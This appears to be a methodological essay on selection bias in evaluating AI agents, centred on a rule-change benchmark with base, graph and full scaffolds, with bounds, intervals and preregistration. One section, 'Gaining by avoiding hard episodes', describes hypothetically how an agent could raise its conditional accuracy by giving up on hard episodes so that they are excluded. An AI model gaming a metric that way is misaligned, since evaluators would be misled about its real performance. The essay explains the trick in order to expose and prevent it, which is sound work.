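| Ability | Episodes that count | Who controls this | A stop right after the change, with no further test |
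|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fixed rule | All those in which the rule never changes | The experimenter, if the rule is fixed throughout | Cannot happen |
| Revising a rule after contrary evidence | Those in which a test has contradicted the old rule | Mostly the agent | Left out |
| Noticing an unannounced change | All those in which the rule has changed | The experimenter sets N; the agent decides how long to test | Counted as a failure |

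Control matters because an agent that decides which of its episodes count can leave out the hard ones. Suppose one agent triggers the change in 100 episodes and sees the old pair fail each time. It finds a new working set and solves the rule in 10 episodes, and gives up in the other 90. It scores 100% under the published condition, which excludes the 90 failures because they still have exactly N activations. A second agent keeps going, finds a working set in all 100 episodes and solves the rule in 90, so it scores 90%. If episodes counted from the first contradiction, the two agents would score 10% and 90%. Whether a timeout should count also depends on whether the agent controls it.

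Experimenters can also remove the agent's choice of when to stop. *HESP* (2026), a study of agents that investigate alerts, separately varied who chose the next check and who could end the investigation. When a controller program could end it, a model that otherwise never reached a conclusion did so, but completion fell slightly for models that already reached conclusions without it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) used a version of the blicket task in which the model alternates between guessing and testing for a fixed 45 turns. If the rule changed partway through such a session, the agent could not avoid the new rule by submitting early, and its guesses would show when it gave up the old one.

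Fixing the tests as well would give every agent the same evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues did this by showing several models the same records of earlier tests. Even when the records left only one possible rule, most models fell short of near-perfect accuracy on conjunctive rules, so their errors could not all be due to poor exploration. But a learner may do worse with tests it didn't choose. When Samiei and colleagues had adults watch another person's tests of a conjunctive rule, 45% identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who ran the tests themselves.

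## Selection when agents are scored on different episodes

Even a sensible eligibility rule can produce a misleading comparison, because each agent's behavior affects which of its episodes count. Optional school exams have the same problem. Suppose a district randomly assigns 100 pupils to small classes and 100 to regular classes, and later compares their scores on a college entrance exam that pupils can skip.

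| Pupils | Regular classes | Small classes |
|---|---|---|
| Would take the exam after either kind of class | 40, average 1,050 | 40, average 1,070 |
| Would take it only after a small class | Do not take it | 10, average 900 |
| All who take the exam | 40, average 1,050 | 50, average 1,036 |

Small classes raise the scores of the first group by 20 points, but the average for small classes is 14 points lower. Both averages are correct, but comparing them is misleading because small classes also led ten weaker pupils to take the exam. The exam takers therefore differed between the two groups of 100, even though random assignment had made the full groups alike.

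### Conditioning on a post-treatment variable

In causal inference, a post-treatment variable is one that the treatment can affect. If class size is the treatment, taking the exam is a post-treatment variable. When researchers compare scaffolds, the scaffold is the treatment and eligibility is a post-treatment variable. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule that a comparison restricted to one observed value of such a variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is as good as random.

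In the rule-change experiment, the agent's thoroughness could cause this problem. It can vary from run to run, and it may affect both whether the agent gets past the change and whether it then finds the new rule. If the base agent gets past the change only on its most thorough runs, while the context graph helps the agent get past it on careless runs too, the base agent is scored only on its best runs and the comparison understates the graph's benefit. The comparison could instead overstate the benefit if the base agent keeps testing mostly when it is confused, because its eligible episodes would then be its worst ones.

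In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2009) faced this problem with data from a randomized experiment on the Job Corps, a US program that gives low-income young people education and job training. Only people with jobs have wages, and the program changed how many people had jobs. Employment in the program group was lower during the first half of the four-year study and higher during the second, so a simple comparison of wages would have compared different kinds of people. Lee also mentions a real counterpart to the exam example, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Researchers later compared the pupils' SAT or ACT scores, but not all of them had scores.

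### The selection gap

If researchers can also score the excluded cases, they can calculate exactly how much the exclusion changed the result. Pan and Pan did this for faithfulness (the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer), which some studies measure only on problems the model answered correctly.

Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each model solved the original problem and, as a separate task, a version with one intermediate value replaced. A program computed the correct answer to both. Let C be 1 if the model got the original right and 0 if not, and define A the same way for the edited version. Their faithfulness score is the average of A.

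Over all problems, the score is E[A], where E means the average. Over only the problems that the model originally got right, it is E[AC] ÷ P(C = 1), because AC is 1 only when both answers are right. The selection gap is the second score minus the first:

gap = E[AC] ÷ P(C = 1) − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1)) ÷ P(C = 1)

= Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the model tends to get the edited version right on the same problems where it got the original right. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the model works.

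For the model GLM-5.3, the counts were as follows.

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The score is 507 ÷ 1,000 = 50.7% on all problems and 299 ÷ 515 = 58.1% on those with correct original answers, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The formula gives the same result:

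gap = (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) ÷ 0.515 = 7.4 points

A positive gap is unsurprising here because getting the edited version right takes arithmetic skill as well as faithful reasoning, and a model that makes mistakes on a problem will often make them on both versions.

### When the gap vanishes

The gap can also be written as the share of wrong answers times the difference in score between right and wrong answers:

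gap = 0.485 × (58.1% − 42.9%) = 7.4 points

The gap is therefore zero in two cases. The first is when the model answers every problem correctly, so the filter removes nothing. Pan and Pan confirmed this with two models that had perfect accuracy. GLM-5.3 had no measurable gap on a set of logic circuits, where its accuracy was 99.5%. The second case is when the score is the same for problems the model got right and problems it got wrong, so it doesn't matter which ones the filter removes.

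Part of GLM-5.3's gap is associated with problem length. Each problem had between 1 and 11 operations that Pan and Pan could edit. The model got 75% of the one-operation problems right but 30% of those with eleven. It also handled 92% of the edits to one-operation problems correctly, but 32 to 55% for problems with three or more. Selecting correct answers therefore favors shorter problems, which have higher faithfulness scores.

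To measure this part, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by their number of operations, D, and split the covariance:

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first term comes from differences between the groups and the second from the relationship within them. Differences between the groups account for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% (95% interval 26.8 to 69.1%). This association does not show that length caused the gap. Grouping the same records by how far the edit moved the right answer gives a share of only 26.6%.

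The size of the gap differs between models, so it does not cancel out when someone compares them.

| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all problems | Faithfulness, correct originals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first on all problems and third on the filtered ones. The top three are close enough that their order could be due to chance, and only the gaps for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are statistically significant on their own. Larger reversals are possible in theory. For example, a hypothetical model that is faithful 70% of the time could score 31% after filtering, while one that is faithful 45% of the time scores 50%, because the first model's written reasoning almost never leads to a right answer and most of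 its right answers come from elsewhere. Such a reversal becomes rare once written reasoning leads to a right answer even 5% of the time without a shortcut, and Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main runs.

Their advice is to score every problem whenever possible. This isn't possible in the rule-change experiment, because an agent that submits before the rule changes never attempts the new rule. That episode has no value of A, so the gap can't be calculated.

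### Principal strata

Rubin discusses a medical version of this problem in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*. A trial tests how a drug affects patients' quality of life, but some patients die before the researchers measure it. Comparing the survivors can mislead, because the drug may have changed who survived.

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed grouping patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, and called these groups principal strata. Applying this grouping to the base and graph agents gives four strata.

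| Eligible under the base agent | Eligible under the graph agent | Whose conditional accuracy the episode enters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| Yes | No | The base agent's only |
| No | Yes | The graph agent's only |
| No | No | Neither |

An episode's stratum is defined by what would happen under both agents, so it doesn't depend on which one actually ran. Only in the first stratum would both agents face the new rule and find something that works under it. A difference in accuracy within that stratum is an effect of the graph, because the agents are compared on the same episodes. In the experiment, the base agent's conditional accuracy also includes episodes from the second stratum, and the graph agent's includes episodes from the third.

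*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to this approach because such effects concern an unknown subset of the population, which may be small or empty, and estimating them depends on assumptions no experiment can test. A patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees both outcomes. This is less of a problem with language models, because researchers can give the same questions to two versions of a model and see which ones each version answers.

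### A model that answered fewer questions

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write short, plain answers in Korean, then trained it further for safety. Han tested both versions on KoBBQ, a test of social bias. Many of its questions ask which of two people did something without giving enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". A common measure of bias is the share of stereotyped choices among the questions where the model chose a person.

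After safety training, the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, out of 8,139 questions, and the earlier version had already given 517 of those 535. Yet the share of stereotyped answers among answers other than "unknown" rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, which makes the model look more biased. The share rose because safety training had mostly taught the model to say "unknown", and the model did so at a higher rate on questions where it would otherwise have given a non-stereotyped answer.

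Han declined to use such shares as evidence of the model's preferences, because training had changed which questions it answered. Both versions answered only 35% of the questions that at least one of them answered. Readers can also use Han's published counts to compare the two versions on the same questions.

| Questions | Stereotyped share before safety training | Stereotyped share after |
|---|---|---|
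| Answered by both versions (564) | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Answered only before (1,056) | 82.4% | No answer |
| Answered only after (11) | No answer | 100% |
| All that the version answered | 86.2% of 1,620 | 93.0% of 575 |

The share hardly changed on the 564 questions that both versions answered. The apparent increase came almost entirely from the 1,056 questions that dropped out. But this comparison covers only 7% of the test and can't show what the later version would have chosen on questions it declined to answer.

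Han relied on a joint measure rather than the conditional share. The joint measure, stereotyped answers as a share of all scored questions, fell from 17.2% to 6.7%.

The study had a similar problem with response length. Training for a plain style had cut how often the model included required warnings in financial advice by about 22 points, and Han tested whether shorter answers explained the drop. A regression that adjusted for length reversed the sign of the effect, but Han rejected that result because the training itself affects length. Han then assigned each version a length for its answers. The difference shrank to between 3 and 5 points at assigned lengths of 400 characters or more, and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. Assigning the length avoided the selection problem because the model no longer determined it.

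### Bounds on the graph's effect

When researchers can't tell which episodes belong to which stratum, they can still calculate the largest and smallest effects that fit the data. Lee's method for the Job Corps assumes monotonicity, which means that the treatment moves people into the sample or out of it but never both. If the program only ever helps people find jobs, for example, everyone who would work without it would also work with it. The program group then contains extra workers, and comparing employment rates shows how many. Nobody knows which workers they are, so Lee removes that number from the bottom of that group's wage distribution to get the highest possible effect and from the top to get the lowest.

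Alderete and colleagues did not calculate bounds, but they published the counts needed to do so. Under the harder new rule, each agent ran 50 episodes. The base agent solved 22 of its 30 eligible episodes (73.3%) and the graph agent solved 31 of its 33 (93.9%), a difference of 20.6 percentage points.

First assume that every episode eligible under the base agent would also be eligible under the graph agent.

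1. All 30 of the base agent's eligible episodes are then eligible under both agents, and its accuracy on them is 22 ÷ 30 = 73.3%.
2. The graph agent's 33 eligible episodes consist of 30 that are eligible under both agents and 3 extra ones.
3. If the 3 extra episodes were all correct, the graph agent solved 28 of the other 30, or 93.3%.
4. If the 3 extra episodes included both of its errors, it solved all of the other 30, or 100%.

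The effect is therefore between

93.3 − 73.3 = +20.0 points

100 − 73.3 = +26.7 points

The observed difference of 20.6 points is near the bottom of this range.

Without the assumption, the two agents' eligible episodes may overlap much less. But 60% of episodes are eligible under one agent and 66% under the other, so at least 60 + 66 − 100 = 26% must be eligible under both, or 13 of the 50 episodes. Lee credits this argument to Zhang and Rubin.

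The effect is smallest if the base agent solved all 13 and the graph agent made both of its errors among them:

11 ÷ 13 − 13 ÷ 13 = 84.6% − 100% = −15.4 points

It is largest if the graph agent solved all 13 and the base agent made all eight of its errors among them:

13 ÷ 13 − 5 ÷ 13 = 100% − 38.5% = +61.5 points

The range narrows as the overlap grows.

| Episodes eligible under both agents (of 50) | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
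|---|---|---|
| 13 (the minimum) | −15.4 | +61.5 |
| 20 | −10.0 | +40.0 |
| 25 | +4.0 | +32.0 |
| 30 (the maximum) | +20.0 | +26.7 |

The effect must be positive if the overlap is at least 25 episodes, but it could be zero if the overlap is 24. The counts alone therefore don't show that the graph helped, but a much weaker assumption than complete overlap would be enough.

Lee's results depend on assumptions in a similar way. Even allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out wage effects at four years below −3.7% and above 11.2%. A method that made no assumption about who gets a job gave a range from −75% to 80%.

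The agents' ranges do not include sampling error, which would widen them. The base agent's 73.3% has a 95% Wilson interval of 56% to 86%. The number of extra episodes is also uncertain, because a difference between 30 and 33 out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

### Is the assumption plausible?

Lee calls monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" from the outcome, the treatment and the selection status alone. Its plausibility depends on what the treatment does. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes monotonicity for survival in a trial of telecare, which is reasonable because remote support is unlikely to cause deaths. There is less reason to assume it for the graph.

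There is some evidence in its favor. The graph's guidelines encourage testing, and under the harder rule the graph agent triggered the change more often than the base agent. But the graph agent also stopped at exactly N activations twice as often as the base agent, which made those episodes ineligible. The graph's final stage, verification, could sometimes lead an agent to submit when the base agent would have kept testing.

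The easy-rule results are also weak evidence against the assumption that the graph never makes an episode ineligible. If the assumption held, the graph agent's true eligibility rate could not be lower than the base agent's. With the change after three activations, 81 of the base agent's 110 episodes were eligible, compared with 75 of the graph agent's, but this difference is within sampling error. The new rule was also different, and the assumption may hold for one rule and not the other.

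A stronger reason to doubt the assumption is that it requires the two agents to agree on 47 of the 50 episodes, or 94%. Of the 50, 30 would be eligible under both agents, 17 under neither and 3 only under the graph agent. That much agreement would be surprising, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness to their choices, and the seeds fixed the environment but not the model's responses. Even the same agent might get past the change on one run and stop before it on the next.

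If the setups were interchangeable and chance alone decided which runs were eligible, both agents would be eligible in about 40% of pairs (0.60 × 0.66), or 20 of 50, and the assumption would be false. The range for an overlap of 20 would be wider than necessary. One agent's eligibility would be unrelated to the other's accuracy, so the observed difference of 20.6 points would be a fair estimate for pairs in which both were eligible. But the pairing would be arbitrary, and each agent's eligible runs could still be unusually thorough or unusually confused, so the difference would not isolate the graph's effect on how well an equally thorough agent reasons.

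Researchers could run each agent many times on each setup to measure how much eligibility depends on the setup and how much on chance. If it depends mainly on the setup, they could compare the agents on setups where both usually get past the change.

### The full agent

The same calculations apply to the full agent, which has both the graph and the monitors. It solved 41 of its 43 eligible episodes.

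| Comparison | Observed difference | Range with the assumption | Range without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to graph | +20.6 | +20.0 to +26.7 | −15.4 to +61.5 |
| Base to full | +22.0 | +20.0 to +26.7 | −4.3 to +34.8 |
| Graph to full | +1.4 | 0.0 to +6.1 | −7.7 to +7.7 |

Each row relies on the assumption that every episode eligible under the first agent would also be eligible under the second. This assumption is more plausible for the full agent than for the graph agent. Under the easy rule, 96 of the full agent's 110 episodes were eligible, more than for either of the other agents, and its rule-change monitor is designed to keep it testing. Even without the assumption, the range for the base-to-full comparison is much narrower than for the base-to-graph comparison, because at least 23 of the 50 episodes must be eligible under both the base and full agents. The evidence that the full scaffold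 improves performance on the new rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that the graph alone does.

The last row gives no clear sign that the monitors improve reasoning, but the graph agent's score was already too close to the ceiling to show a large improvement.

### What a difference in conditional accuracy means

A defender of conditional accuracy can reply that each score correctly describes its agent and is a useful measure of how often that agent finishes the job once it has gotten past the change and found something that works. Someone who plans to use one of the agents under the same conditions doesn't need to know how the other would have done on the same episodes.

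The reply is correct within its limits, but problems arise when someone reads the difference between the scores as an effect on reasoning, as Alderete and colleagues do when they write that the context graph "drives reasoning quality". This claim is about how the same agent would perform on the same episodes if it had the graph. The pattern of the base agent's errors also supports the claim, but the size of the effect is less certain than the difference between the scores suggests.

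A joint measure, the share of all 50 episodes in which an agent both got past the change and solved the new rule, avoids the selection problem because every episode counts for both agents. The base agent succeeded in 22 episodes (44%) and the graph agent in 31 (62%). The difference of 18 points is a fair estimate of the graph's total effect on this outcome, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +37. It combines the graph's effect on whether the agent gets past the change with its effect on what the agent does next. To isolate the second effect, researchers could start both agents from the same recorded history just after the old pair first fails, much as the geochemistry study did with its replay from checkpoints.

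## Sample size, choice of metric and reporting

A conditional score also needs enough eligible episodes to be informative. When the rule changed after five activations, the base, graph and full agents all scored 100%, but on only 3, 4 and 19 eligible episodes, respectively.

### Intervals for small denominators

The usual standard error of a success rate p over n episodes is √[p(1 − p)/n]. When p is 100%, this is zero for any n, so the usual 95% interval after three successes runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval doesn't have this flaw. Its lower limit is

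[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. If every episode succeeds, p is 1 and most of the terms cancel, leaving n ÷ (n + 3.84):

3 of 3: 3 ÷ 6.84 = 44%

4 of 4: 4 ÷ 7.84 = 51%

19 of 19: 19 ÷ 22.84 = 83%

An agent that solves only half of such episodes would still get three in a row one time in eight.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. In simulations with 15 observations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the basic bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. The bootstrap performs poorly near the ceiling because resampling three successes, for example, always gives three successes.

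Thirty-five successes without a failure would raise the lower limit to 90%. When the change came after five activations, the base agent was eligible in only 6% of episodes, so it would need about 580 episodes to collect 35 eligible ones. When the change came after three activations, it was eligible in 74% and would need about 48. Choosing a setting that makes more episodes eligible therefore greatly reduces the number of episodes needed.

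Results with larger denominators can still be fragile. The graph agent's lead over the base agent under the harder rule is significant (p = 0.038), but p would rise to 0.07 if the base agent had solved one more eligible episode, or to 0.10 if the graph agent had solved one fewer.

### A metric adopted after the fourth run

Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify reasoning-eligible accuracy in advance. They noticed the exactly-N failures in their fourth run, adopted the three classes of episode and then applied them to every run.

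Several eligibility rules may be defensible and give different answers, so choosing one after seeing the results can produce a difference. The table shows the results of applying five such rules to the same 100 episodes under the harder rule.

| Episodes that count | Base | Graph | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 of 50 (70.0%) | 34 of 50 (68.0%) | −2.0 |
| Those in which the rule changed | 22 of 37 (59.5%) | 31 of 47 (66.0%) | +6.5 |
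| All except exactly-N | 35 of 43 (81.4%) | 34 of 36 (94.4%) | +13.0 |
| More than N activations | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 31 of 33 (93.9%) | +20.6 |
| More than N activations, without timeouts | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | +23.5 |

The last row differs from the one above it because one of the graph agent's two eligible failures was a timeout. A researcher who tried five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would get at least one false positive 23% of the time. The five measures here overlap, so the risk is lower, but still above 5%.

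There is no sign that Alderete and colleagues chose their rule to get a favorable result. They adopted it under the easy rule, where it removed a difference between the agents. The eighth run, the main comparison under the harder rule, came later, so the 20.6-point gap comes from episodes run after they had made their choice.

The researchers tried three harder rules in the seventh run and then, for the eighth, used the one that had separated the agents. Using new episodes in the eighth run protects against a lucky result in the seventh, but the gap was still measured under a rule they picked because it had produced a gap. They describe the fourth and sixth runs as preregistered, but not the eighth. They also name reasoning-eligible accuracy as their main measure, yet call a comparison of raw accuracy their primary result.

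The researchers revised both the task and the scaffolds over more than eleven runs, and they accept that the scaffolds may fit this benchmark too closely. But they note that similar effort, including four major redesigns of the graph, produced no reliable gain when placement order mattered or the detector was unreliable. This is fair evidence that tuning alone doesn't guarantee a gain, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be on a task they hadn't tuned for.

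### What preregistration would add

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why it matters with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, producing 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects stronger than is typical in people, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

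Under Vaccaro's template, researchers state their exclusion criteria and disclose their pilot tests. They can also plan in stages, for example by switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. For the detector, a plan could have listed the three harder rules in order and specified the use of the first one that brought the base agent's reasoning-eligible accuracy below 90%.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because researchers can try many versions and report one. It is harder to stop someone from running the experiment privately and registering it afterwards. For this, Vaccaro relies on disclosure and the risk of being caught. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't prevent this with a model that is already available, and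 proposes registering the experiment for the next model. For the detector, this would mean fixing the rule and the analysis now and running them on a future model, which would also test whether the findings hold beyond Sonnet 4.5.

Finished studies can at least report when each choice was made. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) sorts its choices into three groups, which are those declared before any data, those declared before the relevant data but after other data, and those made after the relevant data. By this standard, reasoning-eligible accuracy belongs in the third group for the fourth run but in the second group for the eighth.

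A study can also have too few eligible episodes to reach its planned sample size. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a preregistered study of 4,320 episodes, planned to recheck 200 cases of a failure it calls collapse. There were only 106, so it rechecked them all and reported the change.

### Errors in the eligibility labels

A program assigns the detector's eligibility labels by counting activations. Other conditions, such as whether a flaw in the benchmark caused a failure, often require a person or a language model to judge the log. If the judge makes more mistakes about one agent than another, the comparison can be wrong even when nearly all the labels are right.

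Suppose agents A and B each run 100 episodes, of which 60 are eligible, and each solves 45 of the eligible ones. Both should score 75%. The judge labels all of A's episodes correctly but wrongly marks 10 of B's 15 eligible failures as ineligible. B's score rises to 45 ÷ 50 = 90%, even though 95% of the judge's 200 labels are correct.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured this kind of distortion in labels for what models said. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The aim was to compare how often models did so under different follow-up prompts. For each prompt, the scorer's net error is

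b = false-positive rate × (1 − p) − false-negative rate × p

where p is the true share of responses with an unsupported claim. The measured difference between two prompts is then wrong by the difference between their values of b. Errors cancel only if b is the same for both.

In a check of 288 responses, the scorer's F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was 0.916. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, but with so few responses per prompt, the variation could be due to chance. A test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence that the scorer's error depends on the prompt. The scorer's labels showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims with a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than with a neutral one, while a separate rater's labels showed a difference of 2.3 points. By that comparison, the scorer overstated the difference by 7.0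 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The rater was also a language model, so its figure may be wrong too.

Crayton recommends labeling the same cases under both conditions and checking whether the difference remains. Estimating the scorer's error rates and correcting for them was much less useful. For another pair of prompts, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

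A judge's errors can vary between agents as well as prompts. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge code from 35 agents and compared their verdicts with test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent, and all three tended to accept more failures from stronger agents. Li then tried correcting each new agent version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version. This increased the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points, so an audit needs to use the outputs of the agents being compared. Li's judges graded patches, not eligibility, but a judge that excused more failures from stronger agents would inflate those agents' conditional accuracy.

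Model judges can also exclude too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 flawed tasks in tau-Bench Airline, but also 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Relying on its labels would leave only 15 of the 50 tasks for the comparison. The researchers recommend checking a model's labels against human judgments on logs that were not used to write its instructions.

### Gaining by avoiding hard episodes

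Even with perfect labels, an agent tuned to conditional accuracy can raise its score by giving up on hard episodes so that the metric excludes them. Suppose a detector benchmark has 100 episodes in which the rule changes, 60 to the easy rule (C alone) and 40 to the harder one (C, D and E together). After the old pair fails, the agent tests each object by itself. It continues if C works and submits its old answer if nothing does. An episode that ends with the old answer has exactly N activations, so reasoning-eligible accuracy excludes it.

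| | Tries every episode | Drops out under the harder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule, correct | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Harder rule, correct | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40, all excluded |
| Eligibility rate | 100% | 60% |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 77% | 95% |
| Correct, of all episodes | 77% | 57% |

Dropping out raises the agent's conditional accuracy by 18 points and lowers the share of all episodes it solves by 20 points. A developer could produce such an agent unintentionally by testing many versions of a scaffold and keeping the one with the highest conditional accuracy.

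Publishing the eligibility rate and the share of all episodes solved would reveal the trick. Counting every episode in which the agent has seen the old pair fail would remove its benefit. Alderete and colleagues' results show no sign of this behavior, since their full agent had the highest eligibility rate under both new rules.

### Fixing eligibility in advance

A more thorough remedy is to design the experiment so that the agent can't affect which episodes count. Each way of doing this makes the task less realistic.

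| Design | On the detector | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Require observations after the change | The agent cannot submit until it has made ten tests under the new rule | Whether it would have kept testing on its own |
| Start all agents in the same state | Every agent continues from a record in which A and B have just failed | Whether it would have reached that point, and how it handles its own history |
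| Use only the hard variant | The rule is C, D and E from the start | Any test of giving up an old rule |

An agent could also infer from a refused submission that something has changed. Giving every episode the same length, whether or not the rule changes, would avoid that. But ten tests don't guarantee useful evidence, since an agent could repeat the same one.

A benchmark can instead supply the evidence itself. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026), agents write programs that have to follow unstated rules. During practice, an agent can submit up to three programs, and the benchmark returns every input on which a program failed. All agents then take the same five kinds of hidden test. The score an agent would get without learning anything is known in advance, from 80% with one rule down to 20% with four, so any higher score reflects learning. In ordinary work, an agent rarely gets such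 a complete list of its mistakes.

The change can also happen between episodes. *EvoBelief* (2026) tests agents in a simulated world where hidden rules determine, for example, how a door opens. It reports episodes before and after the rule switch separately, using random seeds fixed before any run. On one set of tasks, the new agent did no worse than the comparison agent before the switch, matched it just after and had its largest lead later. An agent can't avoid the new rule by finishing an episode early, but this design doesn't test whether it notices a change in the middle of a task.

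*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) starts every model from the same opening steps of another model's work on a task. The researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution, though they could show how the code was organized or which files might matter. The shared start makes the comparison fairer, but it gives every model help it wouldn't normally have. The geochemistry replay instead continued a model's own episodes, but it didn't compare different agents.

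*AdaExploreBench* makes the broader objection that tasks with predetermined evidence don't test an agent's ability to gather evidence. Researchers can address this by running each task in two versions, with free exploration to measure how often agents succeed and with a fixed start to compare how well they use the same evidence.

### A model report for the harder rule

The following report covers the main comparison under the harder rule, with 95% Wilson intervals in parentheses.

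| | Base | Graph | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pre-switch, correct | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Exactly-N, wrong | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Eligible, correct | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Eligible, wrong | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Raw accuracy | 70% (56–81%) | 68% (54–79%) | 90% (79–96%) |
| Eligibility rate | 60% | 66% | 86% |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 73.3% (56–86%) | 93.9% (80–98%) | 95.3% (85–99%) |
| Eligible and correct, of all episodes | 44% (31–58%) | 62% (48–74%) | 82% (69–90%) |

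The scores need these notes beside them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 1.0, with up to 75 steps |
| Exclusion rule | Leave out episodes with N or fewer activations |
| Reason for the rule | Agents that stop before the change never face the new rule; those that stop at exactly N have probably seen no evidence of it |
| When the researchers set it | After the fourth run and before this one, the eighth |
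| Preregistration | None described for this run |
| Who decides eligibility | The experimenters set N, the agent decides how long to test, and a program counts activations |
| Choice of task | The researchers tried three harder rules in 120 earlier episodes and kept one that separated the agents |
| Excluded failures | All 24 gave the old answer, A and B |
| Eligible failures | Base: eight named all five objects. Graph: one named too many objects and one timed out. Full: two named too many objects |
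| Base-to-graph difference | +20.6 points (p = 0.038) in reasoning-eligible accuracy; as an effect on the same episodes, anywhere from −15.4 to +61.5 without further assumptions |
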